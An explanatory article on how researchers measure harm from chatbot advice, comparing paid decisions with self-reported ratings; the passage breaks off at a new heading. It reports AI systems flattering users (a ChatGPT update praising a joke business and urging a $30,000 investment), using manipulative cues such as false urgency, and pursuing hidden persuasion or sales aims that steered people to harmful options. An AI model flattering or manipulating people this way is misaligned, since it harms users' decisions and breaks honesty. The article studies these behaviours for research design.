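# Measuring the harm of AI advice with paid decisions instead of self-reports

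## Background: advice, decisions and payment

In an incentivized experiment on AI advice, people consult an AI system and then make a decision that affects how much money they receive. Economists developed the method over more than half a century of research on markets, gambles and bargaining, and some researchers now use it to test whether advice from chatbots such as ChatGPT leaves people better or worse off. People may like advice and feel persuaded by it without benefiting from it.

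Many people already ask chatbots about money. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors (people investing their own savings). Of these, 54% had used AI to get investment information, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Most of the concern about such advice has focused on two ways it might go wrong.

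### Sycophancy and manipulation

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users, agree with them or argue for what they already lean towards. A well-known case followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then running in ChatGPT. When one user described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released the update because the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it, and it gave their reaction more weight than the unease of a few expert testers.

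*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that validating a correct claim is helpful rather than sycophantic, so a researcher has to know whether the user was right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition of sycophancy to Sharma and colleagues: answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That definition also requires a truth to check against, and often there is none. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they may have done something wrong. A chatbot that replies "you did what is right for you" contradicts the user's words but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

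Manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. A chatbot persuades an investor rationally when it points out a fund's lower fees, but manipulates the investor when it invents a deadline to get a signature before the fees are compared.

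Experiments rarely isolate manipulation in this strict sense. Most test an AI told to steer people's choices towards a set goal, whether or not it uses manipulation to do so. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt, in conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Most of the responses participants read therefore contained none of the eight cues, and ordinary argument could have changed their minds.

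### What people say, what they give up, how well they choose

Suppose a participant in an experiment receives $10. She can keep it or invest it in a venture with a 25% chance of paying $30 and a 75% chance of paying nothing. She is inclined to invest and asks a chatbot, which praises her instinct. The researcher must decide what to record.

It is easiest for the researcher to record what she says, by asking her to rate the venture from 1 to 7 or to state how likely she would be to invest. These are self-reported outcomes, meaning attitudes, ratings or intentions that a participant states at no financial cost. Cheng and colleagues used them in a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been, how willing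 they were to repair the relationship, how much they trusted the chatbot and whether they would use it again. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The study did not measure whether anyone later apologised.

Researchers can also measure what a participant gives up after the chat. She might be able to spend $1 of her own fee on a detailed prospectus, or ten unpaid minutes on an application form. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large studies of British adults built around such requests. After a chatbot argued for a petition, participants could sign the real petition with their name and email address. In one of the studies, they could also donate bonus money to the organisation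 behind it or click a screen up to 100 times to raise more for it. People are less likely to give a signature, money or effort out of politeness than a high rating, and what they say can differ from what they do. But these measures don't show whether a decision was wise, because someone who gives away £1 after talking to a chatbot may have spent it exactly as she would wish.

The researcher tests how well she chooses by letting her keep or invest a real $10, drawing the venture's result and paying her accordingly. The expected payoff of each choice is the sum of its possible payments, each multiplied by its probability. This is ¼ × $30 + ¾ × $0 = $7.50 for investing and $10 for keeping the money. Investing therefore costs her $2.50 on average, and if the chatbot talked her into it, this amount is a first estimate of the cost of the advice.

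The estimate uses the odds at the time of the choice, not the outcome. One investor in four will receive $30, but her decision was no better than those of the other three. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, make the same point with an umbrella, which can be the right thing to carry given the forecast even if the afternoon stays dry. They add that participants must know how their decisions will be scored, a condition that researchers often neglect. Otherwise, each participant guesses at a goal and the researcher compares answers to different questions. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in people's choices, only 10 had given participants enough information, in even one version of the task, to work out the best choice.

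Sacrifices and paid decisions are both incentivized outcomes, meaning choices or reports that change what the participant earns or gives up. The finance task of Akbulut and colleagues begins with a hypothetical choice and ends with one involving real money. British participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a chatbot that favoured one fund, and divided the money again. Next, they could ask to see a professional adviser about applying the same plan to their own finances. Finally, they received a £1 bonus, which they could keep or stake on their plan, where it could double, stay the same or halve. Because neither fund was the wrong choice, even this last step shows only that the chatbot influenced participants, not that its advice cost them money.

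Greubel and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid that ambiguity. Participants chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index, with fees set so that one provider left the investor with more money whatever the market did. A chatbot promoted one of the two, picked at random. Anyone it persuaded to choose the costlier provider ended up with less money than the other provider would have left them.

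### Random assignment

The $2.50 can be attributed to the chatbot only if the participant would have kept her money without its advice. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the advice, so researchers compare groups. Suppose 70 of 100 people who consulted the chatbot invest, compared with 55 of 100 who decided alone. If participants chose whether to consult it, the gap is weak evidence that the advice changed anyone's decision, because the people keenest to invest may also be the most likely to seek encouragement. Random assignment rules out this explanation by letting chance decide who uses the chatbot, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. In groups of this size, luck could easily produce a gap of five percentage points, but would seldom produce one of fifteen.

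Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, first ask participants which way they are leaning, then randomly assign them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. Because the researchers record this leaning before participants receive any advice, they can see whether the conversation strengthens or weakens it.

### Risk aversion

Risk aversion means preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. Given a choice between $5 and a coin toss for $10 or nothing, a risk-averse person takes the $5, and might also take a sure $4 over the toss. Most people are risk-averse even when little is at stake. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026), a critical review of how economists run experiments, cites a 2002 study by Holt and Laury in which about two-thirds of participants made risk-averse choices although every prize was below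 $4.

This makes paid decisions harder to interpret. If the venture instead paid $30 with one chance in two, its expected payoff would be $15, and a chatbot that talked the participant out of it would cost her $5 on average. But if she is cautious, the chatbot might have steered her to the option she prefers. Similarly, someone who enjoys a long shot could knowingly choose the original venture and consider the thrill worth $2.50. Expected payoff measures only money, so treating a lower one as harm requires a further assumption about what the person wants, unless one option pays less in every case, as with the two fund providers.

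### Incentive compatibility

Paying people is not enough to make them answer honestly. The payment rule must also be incentive compatible, meaning that the truthful answer, or the choice they really prefer, pays best. Suppose the participant now holds a ticket for the original venture and would sell it for as little as $4. If the researcher asks for her lowest price and promises to pay whatever she names, up to $10, she will say $10. Suppose instead that a computer draws a price at random between $0 and $10. If the draw is at least as high as the price she named, she sells at the drawn price, and otherwise she keeps the ticket. Her best answer is now her true lowest price, $4, because naming $6 could lose her a sale at $5 that she would have welcomed, and naming $2 could force her to sell at $3.

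A flat fee gives a participant no reason to lie, but also no reason to think, because every answer earns the same. The formal definition in Healy's lecture slides *Incentive Compatible Experiments* therefore requires that people, whatever their tastes, strictly prefer the payment that follows from their true choices to the payment from any other answer. With a single decision, experimenters can meet this requirement by giving people what they chose, but with several decisions they also need assumptions about how people view the payments together.

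A payment rule that makes truthful answers the best choice in theory does not always get truthful answers from real people. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews tests of whether payment rules are behaviorally incentive compatible, meaning that real people who are shown the rule answer truthfully. The most popular methods of paying people to report their beliefs fail those tests.

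### Why economists pay and others often do not

Economists assume that thinking takes effort and that people limit it, so they expect careless answers when these earn as much as careful ones. *Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001) lists four reasons for the custom of paying for performance. One is that economists believe payment reduces the scatter in people's answers. Another is that money is easier to measure out than most other rewards. A third is that nearly everyone wants more money, and nobody tires of it during an experiment. The most important reason is that economic theory defines a best choice, so an experimenter can attach the largest payment to it.

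The custom became a rule. Hertwig and Ortmann cite a search of the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997, which found that every published experiment had paid participants by performance. Economists also ban deception, partly for the same reason, since participants who doubt the promised payment have no reason to treat the choice as real. By that standard, the DeepMind finance task would have trouble getting into an economics journal, because participants learned at the end that nobody had invested their bonuses.

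Psychologists mostly pay participants a flat fee or give course credit. Hertwig and Ortmann examined 186 decision experiments from one journal, all suited to payment by performance, and found that 48 (26%) used it. The share fell to 15% when they excluded studies by economists and by a few psychologists known for paying this way. One reason is that psychologists tend to assume volunteers already want to do well. Another is that many topics they study, such as the choice of a partner, have no agreed best answer to reward.

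Much research on AI advice is in the same position. Researchers cannot pay participants for taking the right view of a quarrel with a sister when nobody can say what the right view is. Ethics is another limit. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to inflict real harm on participants, so they use small losses as an indicator of larger ones. Habit is probably part of the reason too. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies, published up to 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Of these, 47 described a base payment plus a bonus, 41 mentioned only base pay, and most did not explain how the amount was chosen. Payment tied to choices has been even rarer in research on sycophancy and persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann say that other current studies of sycophancy's effects focus on beliefs and attitudes, and Hackenburg and colleagues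 make the same complaint about work on AI persuasion.

Economists can overstate the case for paying participants. Gneezy cites a review of 74 experiments in which the most common finding was that performance pay did not change average performance, though it often moved answers closer to the best one. Another review found that pay improved performance in only about half the studies. So a researcher cannot assume that a bonus made participants think harder about a chatbot's advice. But payment lets the researcher measure a mistake in dollars, which no rating scale can do. When the participant with $10 puts it into the venture, the researcher can value the mistake at $2.50 and ask how much of it the chatbot caused.

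## Deciding whether self-reports are enough

Ratings are cheap to collect and can cover almost any subject, so researchers need a reason to pay for anything more. The best reason is that ratings sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion. Ratings can replace paid decisions only if advice that changes what people say also changes what they do. For a study of whether a chatbot has any influence, it is enough that ratings and behaviour change in the same direction. Comparing chatbots also requires that the one with the larger effect on ratings has the larger effect on behaviour.

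### Signatures and stated support

Two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, run in September 2025 and March 2026, are relevant to both uses. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Participants rated their support for one of eight campaigns, on topics such as facial recognition or pig welfare, and then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most participants, the researchers had instructed the model to win a signature without revealing that aim. About a fifth were in a control group that discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone then rated the campaign again and had the chance to sign its petition. Signing took some commitment because participants had to open a separate website and agree to receive the campaign's emails. The researchers counted only those who finished.

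The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by an average of 8p per person. In the second, they made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p charity payment to that organisation. Stated support for the petition rose too, by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary) in the second experiment. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have correctly concluded that the chatbots were persuasive.

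Ratings did much worse at showing which chatbots were the most persuasive. The first experiment combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt, which made 15 conditions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the conditions with larger effects on support also had larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies, and neither figure differs detectably from zero.

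These correlations compare conditions rather than people, so they don't rule out that people who warmed to a petition were more likely to sign it. They also rest on very few data points. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05 across 15 points, and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18 across eight. About 1,000 people tried each strategy in the second experiment, so chance could shift each signing figure by up to three percentage points either way, and the strongest strategy beat the weakest by only 7.5 percentage points. This noise pulls a correlation towards zero even when the true link is strong. The results therefore don't support ranking chatbots by ratings, but they cannot rule out a fairly close link between attitudes and acts.

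Comparing prompts gives better evidence because the comparison is between large groups of people. In the first experiment, telling models to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion prompts, but the effects on signing were nearly the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the fact-based strategy was again among the best at raising support, but it won the fewest signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the others. Someone choosing a strategy by its support ratings could easily have picked the worst one for getting signatures.

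Hackenburg and colleagues offer an explanation. Stated support rose mostly among people who had not backed the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Facts may persuade the unconvinced without getting sympathisers to act. If so, ratings are a poor measure of sycophancy's effects in particular, since a sycophantic chatbot argues for what the user already favours. A participant inclined to put her $10 into the venture might rate it 6 out of 7 both before and after the chatbot praises her instinct, but invest only because of the praise.

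The actions in these experiments had low stakes, and participants were paid to take part in the conversation. It is unclear whether the same gap between what people say and what they do would appear in decisions about a pension or a vaccination.

Ratings and paid decisions sometimes favor the same persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The AI systems shifted political attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, people gave Save the Children an average of 14.7p more of a £1 bonus after a conversation with an AI system than after one with a canvasser. The two experiments differed in topic and in the strategy the AI followed, so they don't cleanly test whether attitudes predict donations.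 But they suggest that ratings may be good enough to distinguish two very different persuaders, even if they can't distinguish two similar prompts.

The same project found a worse problem with self-reports. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. If people cannot tell when a chatbot has misled them, asking them will miss much of the harm.

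### Willingness to repair a quarrel

The most prominent experiments on how sycophancy affects users rely on self-reported outcomes. Cheng and colleagues first reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third, for a total of 2,405. One of the three is the live chat about a real quarrel. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum, and then gave their ratings. The table shows how many points the sycophantic replies moved those ratings on a seven-point scale.

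| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The direction is the same each time, but the effect on willingness to repair is at least twice as large for imagined disputes as for real ones. This might be because people find it easy to stay stubborn in a quarrel that isn't theirs, or because the disputes differed. In every imagined dispute, the forum had judged the participant's side to be wrong, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked live participants to recall ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. Either way, the figures for imagined disputes are a poor estimate of what happens to real friendships.

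Cheng and colleagues did look at something closer to behaviour. Participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, and the published article includes an exploratory analysis of these messages. Of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but participants didn't have to send theirs to a real person, which is the hard part of apologising.

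It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from flattery. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of the user's behaviour, so some of the gap could come from disapproval making people more contrite. There was no neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot for comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a study of 1,099 people, they found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot neither increased the blame people placed on the other party nor made them less likely to take that party's perspective. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so both results can be right.

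A paid version of the live experiment would need an act with real consequences for the participant. The researchers could offer to deliver her letter, or let her spend part of a $5 bonus on flowers for the other person. They would have to honor the offer and consider the other person, who never agreed to take part. This design would show whether sycophancy stops people from making amends. Even if it does, those people may not have chosen badly, because some are in the right and owe no apology.

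To measure error, the researchers would need a correct answer that they could pay participants for giving. The imagined disputes have one because the forum had already voted on them. Participants could earn money for predicting what share of the forum's readers blamed the person in the dispute, and a sycophantic reply that distorted their predictions would then lower their earnings. But a participant can be sure that she was right and also know that most strangers would disagree, so her prediction of their votes might not show what she thinks of her own conduct.

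### Hypothetical and real payments

Economists often have to put a value on things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. They usually ask people how much they would pay. Economists have long worried about hypothetical bias, which is the difference between that answer and what people pay when the money is real.

*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had used the same method for both the hypothetical and the real question. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people who said they would pay $13.50 would really pay $10. Many economists had believed that people overstate their valuations by more than this, by a factor of two or three. The ratios varied widely, and a few were extremely large, so a researcher cannot simply divide every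 stated amount by 1.35.

Exaggeration in self-reports does little damage to research on AI advice if people exaggerate in the same proportion with and without the advice. Suppose people who decide alone say they would pay $13.50 for a financial newsletter but would really pay $10. If a chatbot raises the real amount to $12, they say $16.20, and the researcher measures an effect of $2.70 instead of $2, which is too large but in the right direction. If the chatbot's enthusiasm instead leads people to state a higher amount without making them willing to pay more, they might again say $16.20 but still pay only $10, and the researcher reports an effect that doesn't exist. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the chatbot itself has widened the gap between what people say and what they do, which flattery seems likely to do.

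Researchers can try to shrink the gap between hypothetical and real decisions without paying anyone. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) covers 131 studies and compares several methods for doing this. One is to stress to participants that their honest answers matter. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, this cut the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. A reduction that large would make payment almost unnecessary, but some earlier studies had cast doubt on such methods, and the instruction may not work as well on people who have just talked with a persuasive chatbot.

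### Paying partisans for accuracy

Unpaid answers can also mislead on factual questions. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than opponents do, even when the question has a correct numerical answer. The two groups may believe different things, or they may be answering to show support for their side.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this in two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008. They asked about facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, and offered some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the opposite way. The bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 with it. This drop of 5.4 points is imprecise, and the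 true figure could be anything from almost zero to about ten. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, also paid respondents for answering "don't know". Small payments for this and for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and many respondents were well aware of how little they knew.

An unpaid survey can therefore overstate how far advice has changed someone's beliefs. A participant who enjoyed a chat may endorse the chatbot's claims because agreeing is pleasant and she loses no money if they are wrong, just as a loyal Republican in 2004 might have reported low unemployment. If she has to bet money on the claims, she has a reason to say what she thinks.

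A message stressing accuracy also reduced bias. In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues told another group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research. Bias was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 in the paid group, and 9.9 in the group that received neither the message nor money. The groups were too small to show that the message was exactly as good as money, but a researcher who cannot afford bonuses loses nothing by including the message.

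Payment also rewards people for looking up the answer, so Prior and colleagues limited the time for each question. Another way to prevent this is to ask about the future, because nobody can look up those answers. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes a study in which the political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for correct economic predictions. This time, he found no evidence that partisans had been exaggerating for effect. So unpaid answers are sometimes sincere, and researchers can't know in advance how much difference payment will make.

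### When a rating is the better measure

Some harms have no price and are hard to detect in any choice people make. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, but if the difference is real, a researcher who had recorded only social behaviour would have missed it. When the harm is in how someone feels, her own report is about the most direct evidence available, and paying her more for one answer than for another would only give her a reason to misreport her feelings.

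Payment can also change the question people answer. Someone who earns money for agreeing with a panel's view of her quarrel will try to guess that view instead of judging the quarrel herself. Payment also changes how carefully people read. In the 2008 survey, the typical respondent spent 30 seconds on the instruction screen when it offered money and 9 seconds when it didn't, though the paid version was also longer. If people usually consult chatbots in a hurry, a bonus could make them more careful than they are at home, and the experiment would understate the harm. For a large investment, the experiment would probably overstate the harm, because people who would think hard about their own savings may not think as hard about a made-up choice.

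### A rule for choosing

The researcher should start from the harm she wants to claim. If it is a feeling, such as loneliness or regret, she should ask participants about it, and preferably ask again some weeks later. If it is a bad decision or a false belief that can be checked, she should observe the decision, as Conlon and Schwardmann do across 30 tasks, or elicit the belief, and pay participants according to the result. Participants' ratings are not enough in these cases, because people cannot report a mistake they haven't noticed. If there is no agreed best answer but the act itself matters, as with an apology, she should give participants a real opportunity to act that requires some sacrifice. She should then claim only that the advice changed what they did.

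A researcher needs both self-reports and paid decisions when the advice might change what people say and what they do by different amounts, which is a risk whenever a chatbot flatters or persuades. If she can collect only self-reports, she can use them in place of paid decisions when an earlier experiment has shown that the two measures change together for similar advice. Even then, conclusions about the direction of the effect are safer than conclusions about its size.

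When a study asks for both a self-report and a decision, the first can influence the second. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about support before offering the petition, and someone who has just declared strong support may feel bound to sign. Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because people who have signed may adjust their ratings to match. With enough participants, the researcher can randomly assign half to give a rating and half to make the decision. With fewer, she can randomise the order and check whether it made a difference.

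## Defining harm: the benchmark choice and the comparison group

To measure the harm of advice, a researcher needs a benchmark for which choice would have served people best and a comparison group to estimate what they would have chosen without the advice. The same decisions can suggest that the advice helped or harmed people, depending on which benchmark and group the researcher picks.

### Payoff loss and average harm

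Payoff loss is the money a participant gives up, on average, by not making the benchmark choice. For the woman with $10 and a venture worth $7.50 on average, the benchmark is to keep the money, so investing all of it has a payoff loss of $2.50. If she could invest part of it, investing $4 would have a payoff loss of $1.

Average harm is the mean payoff without advice minus the mean payoff with it. In the earlier illustration, 55 of 100 people who decided alone invested, compared with 70 of 100 who used the chatbot. The average expected payoff was $8.625 for those who decided alone and $8.25 for those who used the chatbot, so the average harm is 37.5 cents per person. A negative figure would mean the advice helped.

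The benchmark cancels out of this subtraction because both groups had the same best choice available. But the researcher still needs it to justify calling a lower payoff a harm and to work out how much harm was possible. If 95 of 100 people make the worst choice unaided, even terrible advice can do little further damage.

### Four benchmarks

The simplest benchmark is a known right answer. Some of the 30 tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann used have one, such as updating a probability after new evidence. In these objective tasks, talking to the ordinary chatbot made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than no chat did, so the average harm was negative. This benchmark assumes little beyond the answer being correct and participants being paid for it. The researcher still has to decide how to treat people who decline to answer. If a right answer earns £1 and a wrong one costs £1, someone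 with a 40% chance of being right expects to lose 20p by guessing and should say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice makes people less willing to say this, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. A researcher who dropped the non-answers from her data would miss the losses from those extra guesses.

A dominated option pays less than another whatever happens, so it provides a benchmark even when the outcome is uncertain. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied the health plans that 23,894 employees of an American firm chose for themselves. For nearly every plan with a low deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurance does), there was an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible that left the employee with more money however ill she became. Most employees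 chose dominated plans, and their excess spending equalled 24% of their premiums. Neither caution nor expectations about their health could justify the choice. Greubel and colleagues built their two index funds on the same principle. The benchmark assumes only that people prefer more money and that the options differ in nothing else they care about. It does not count most bad advice as harmful, because most bad advice recommends something that could conceivably pay off.

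The researcher can also compare each person's final choice with the choice she made before the advice. This works for any decision, including those with no right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann use it to test whether advice polarizes people by pushing them further in the direction they already leaned. But treating movement as harm assumes that the first choice was good. If a chatbot talks someone out of a foolish investment, her choice changes a lot, but she is better off.

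The most ambitious benchmark is the choice a person would make if she fully understood her options. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, found a way to observe it. They asked people how much they would pay for an investment described in the usual terms, with a sum, an interest rate and a number of days. Without pointing out the connection, they also asked the same people how much they would pay for its payout, described as an amount of money on a certain date. For example, $10 growing by 2% a day for 36 days is the same as about $20.40 in 36 days. Someone who understands compound interest should value both descriptions equally, however impatient she is.

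The gap between the two valuations measures her misunderstanding in dollars. Suppose she would pay $14 for the plain version but only $11 for the complicated one. At a price of $12, she turns down the investment and forgoes $2 of value by her own standards. The most she can lose is the full $3 gap. If the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, her expected loss is the gap squared divided by twice the price range, or 22.5 cents.

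Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to test a short lesson on compound interest. The lesson raised test scores and made people value the investments more, with or without practice questions and feedback, but it narrowed the gap only when it included them. Without them, it raised valuations across the board, including those of people who had started out too optimistic. Because most people underestimate compound growth, the higher valuations alone could be mistaken for success. A version containing only rhetoric, such as Einstein's supposed praise of compound interest, changed valuations about as much as the full lesson. A chatbot that urges every user to save more could produce the same pattern, and a researcher who recorded only that savings rose would report a benefit. The method assumes that people understand the plain description and that their answer to it reflects what they want.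 If the chatbot's encouragement also inflates the plain valuation, the gap will understate the harm.

### When tastes decide

Some paid decisions have no best answer, even for someone who fully understands them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a chance of winning £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Participants either discussed the decision first with a chatbot or another participant, or decided alone. Those who talked to the chatbot pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £30.40 for those who decided alone. Even if advice caused that £4.60 difference, it is a loss to the charity and a gain to the participant, and the experiment can't establish which amount the participant should have given.

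The difference may also be due to chance. The test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot made people less generous, but it doesn't rule out a substantial drop either.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule for such cases. It counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she gives £30 when she decides alone and £25 after a chat, she has chosen each amount in one of the two situations, so the rule does not rank them. Researchers can then report how far the advice moved choices, in which direction and at whose expense, without calling the change a loss. They may be able to say more about parts of the decision that have right answers. If the chatbot misstated the cost of a malaria net, for instance,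 they could correct the figure and see whether participants wanted to change their pledges.

### What each comparison group shows

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the benchmark. Suppose that, in a hypothetical study, a right answer wins £2 and 70 of every 100 people who consult a flattering chatbot answer correctly. The chatbot's average measured effect could range from a gain of 20p per person to a loss of 16p, depending on the comparison group.

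| Comparison group | Right answers per 100 | Average harm of the flattering chatbot | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | −20p (a gain) | Are people better off with this chatbot than with nothing? |
| A static page with the same facts | 72 | 4p | Does the conversation add anything to the information? |
| A neutral AI | 78 | 16p | What does the flattery cost? |
| A human adviser | 66 | −8p (a gain) | What happens if the chatbot replaces a person? |

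Only a comparison with a no-advice group shows whether the advice did harm in absolute terms. But that comparison also picks up the effects of facts people might have found elsewhere and of several more minutes to think. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a paid investment experiment in which 374 people had a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. The search engine represents how people looked for information before chatbots existed. A static page is a tighter control, because the researcher can fill it with the same facts the chatbot tends to give.

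Using a neutral AI as the comparison isolates the effect of the feature that worries people, such as flattery or a hidden sales target. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a trial in which 233 people made hypothetical choices about purchases or personal problems before and after talking to an AI. In the personal scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral AI and in 42.3% with an AI that had a hidden aim. They switched to the best option in 28.2% of cases with the neutral AI and in 11.7% with the other. Because everyone talked to an AI, the trial cannot show how many of the harmful switches in the neutral group would have happened without one, or whether people with the manipulative AI ended up worse off than if they had consulted nobody.

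The result of comparing AI with human advisers depends heavily on who the humans are. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the human advisers were untrained participants who contributed an average of 64.5 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525. Participants rated the chatbot as far more rational and trustworthy, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Yet the two groups pledged similar amounts. Only 64% of participants paired with a human believed they were. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) set a higher standard by using a financial professional's recommendations. In three paid experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than the professional's, although most chose the professional when they could pick. Following advice more often helps people only if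 the advice is good, so researchers still have to compare the payoffs.

### Net gain and gross harm

A comparison of averages can hide a lot of harm. Suppose the researcher also asked the 100 chatbot users for an answer before the chat, and 60 were right. Afterwards 70 were right, because the advice corrected 20 people who had been wrong and misled 10 who had been right. With a £2 prize, the corrections were worth £40 and the new mistakes cost £20, for a net gain of £20, or 20p per person.

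Gross harm is the total loss among people whom the advice made worse off, without subtracting anyone else's gains. Here it is also £20, or 20p per person. A chatbot that corrected 10 people and misled nobody would have the same net gain but no gross harm. The two chatbots would look identical in an experiment that recorded only final answers.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out how much such an experiment can reveal. If 60% of people are right without advice and 70% are right with it, the advice might have harmed nobody. It might also have harmed as many as 30%, if everyone who was wrong with advice would have been right without it. More generally, the share harmed is at least the fall in the share who are right, or zero if that share rises. It is at most the smaller of the share who are right without advice and the share who are wrong with it. A larger sample would not narrow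 this range, because each person makes only one final decision. In the example, gross harm could be anywhere from zero to 60p per person.

Information collected about people before the advice narrows the range, and their first answer is the most useful. If people who decide alone always keep their first answer, then the chat caused every switch from right to wrong, and the share harmed is exactly 10%.

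Some people change their minds without advice, so the no-advice group should also answer twice. Suppose 4 of the 60 people in that group who start out right switch to a wrong answer, and 4 of the 40 who start out wrong switch to the right one. Of the people who began right, 56 would have ended right without advice but only 50 did with it, so the advice harmed between 6 and 10 of them. It may also have harmed up to 4 of those who began wrong, by keeping them from correcting themselves. This narrows the share harmed from between 0% and 30% to between 6% and 14%. People who would have corrected their own mistake matter especially in research on sycophancy, because a chatbot that endorses their first answer may stop them from rechecking it.

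### How asking first changes the answer

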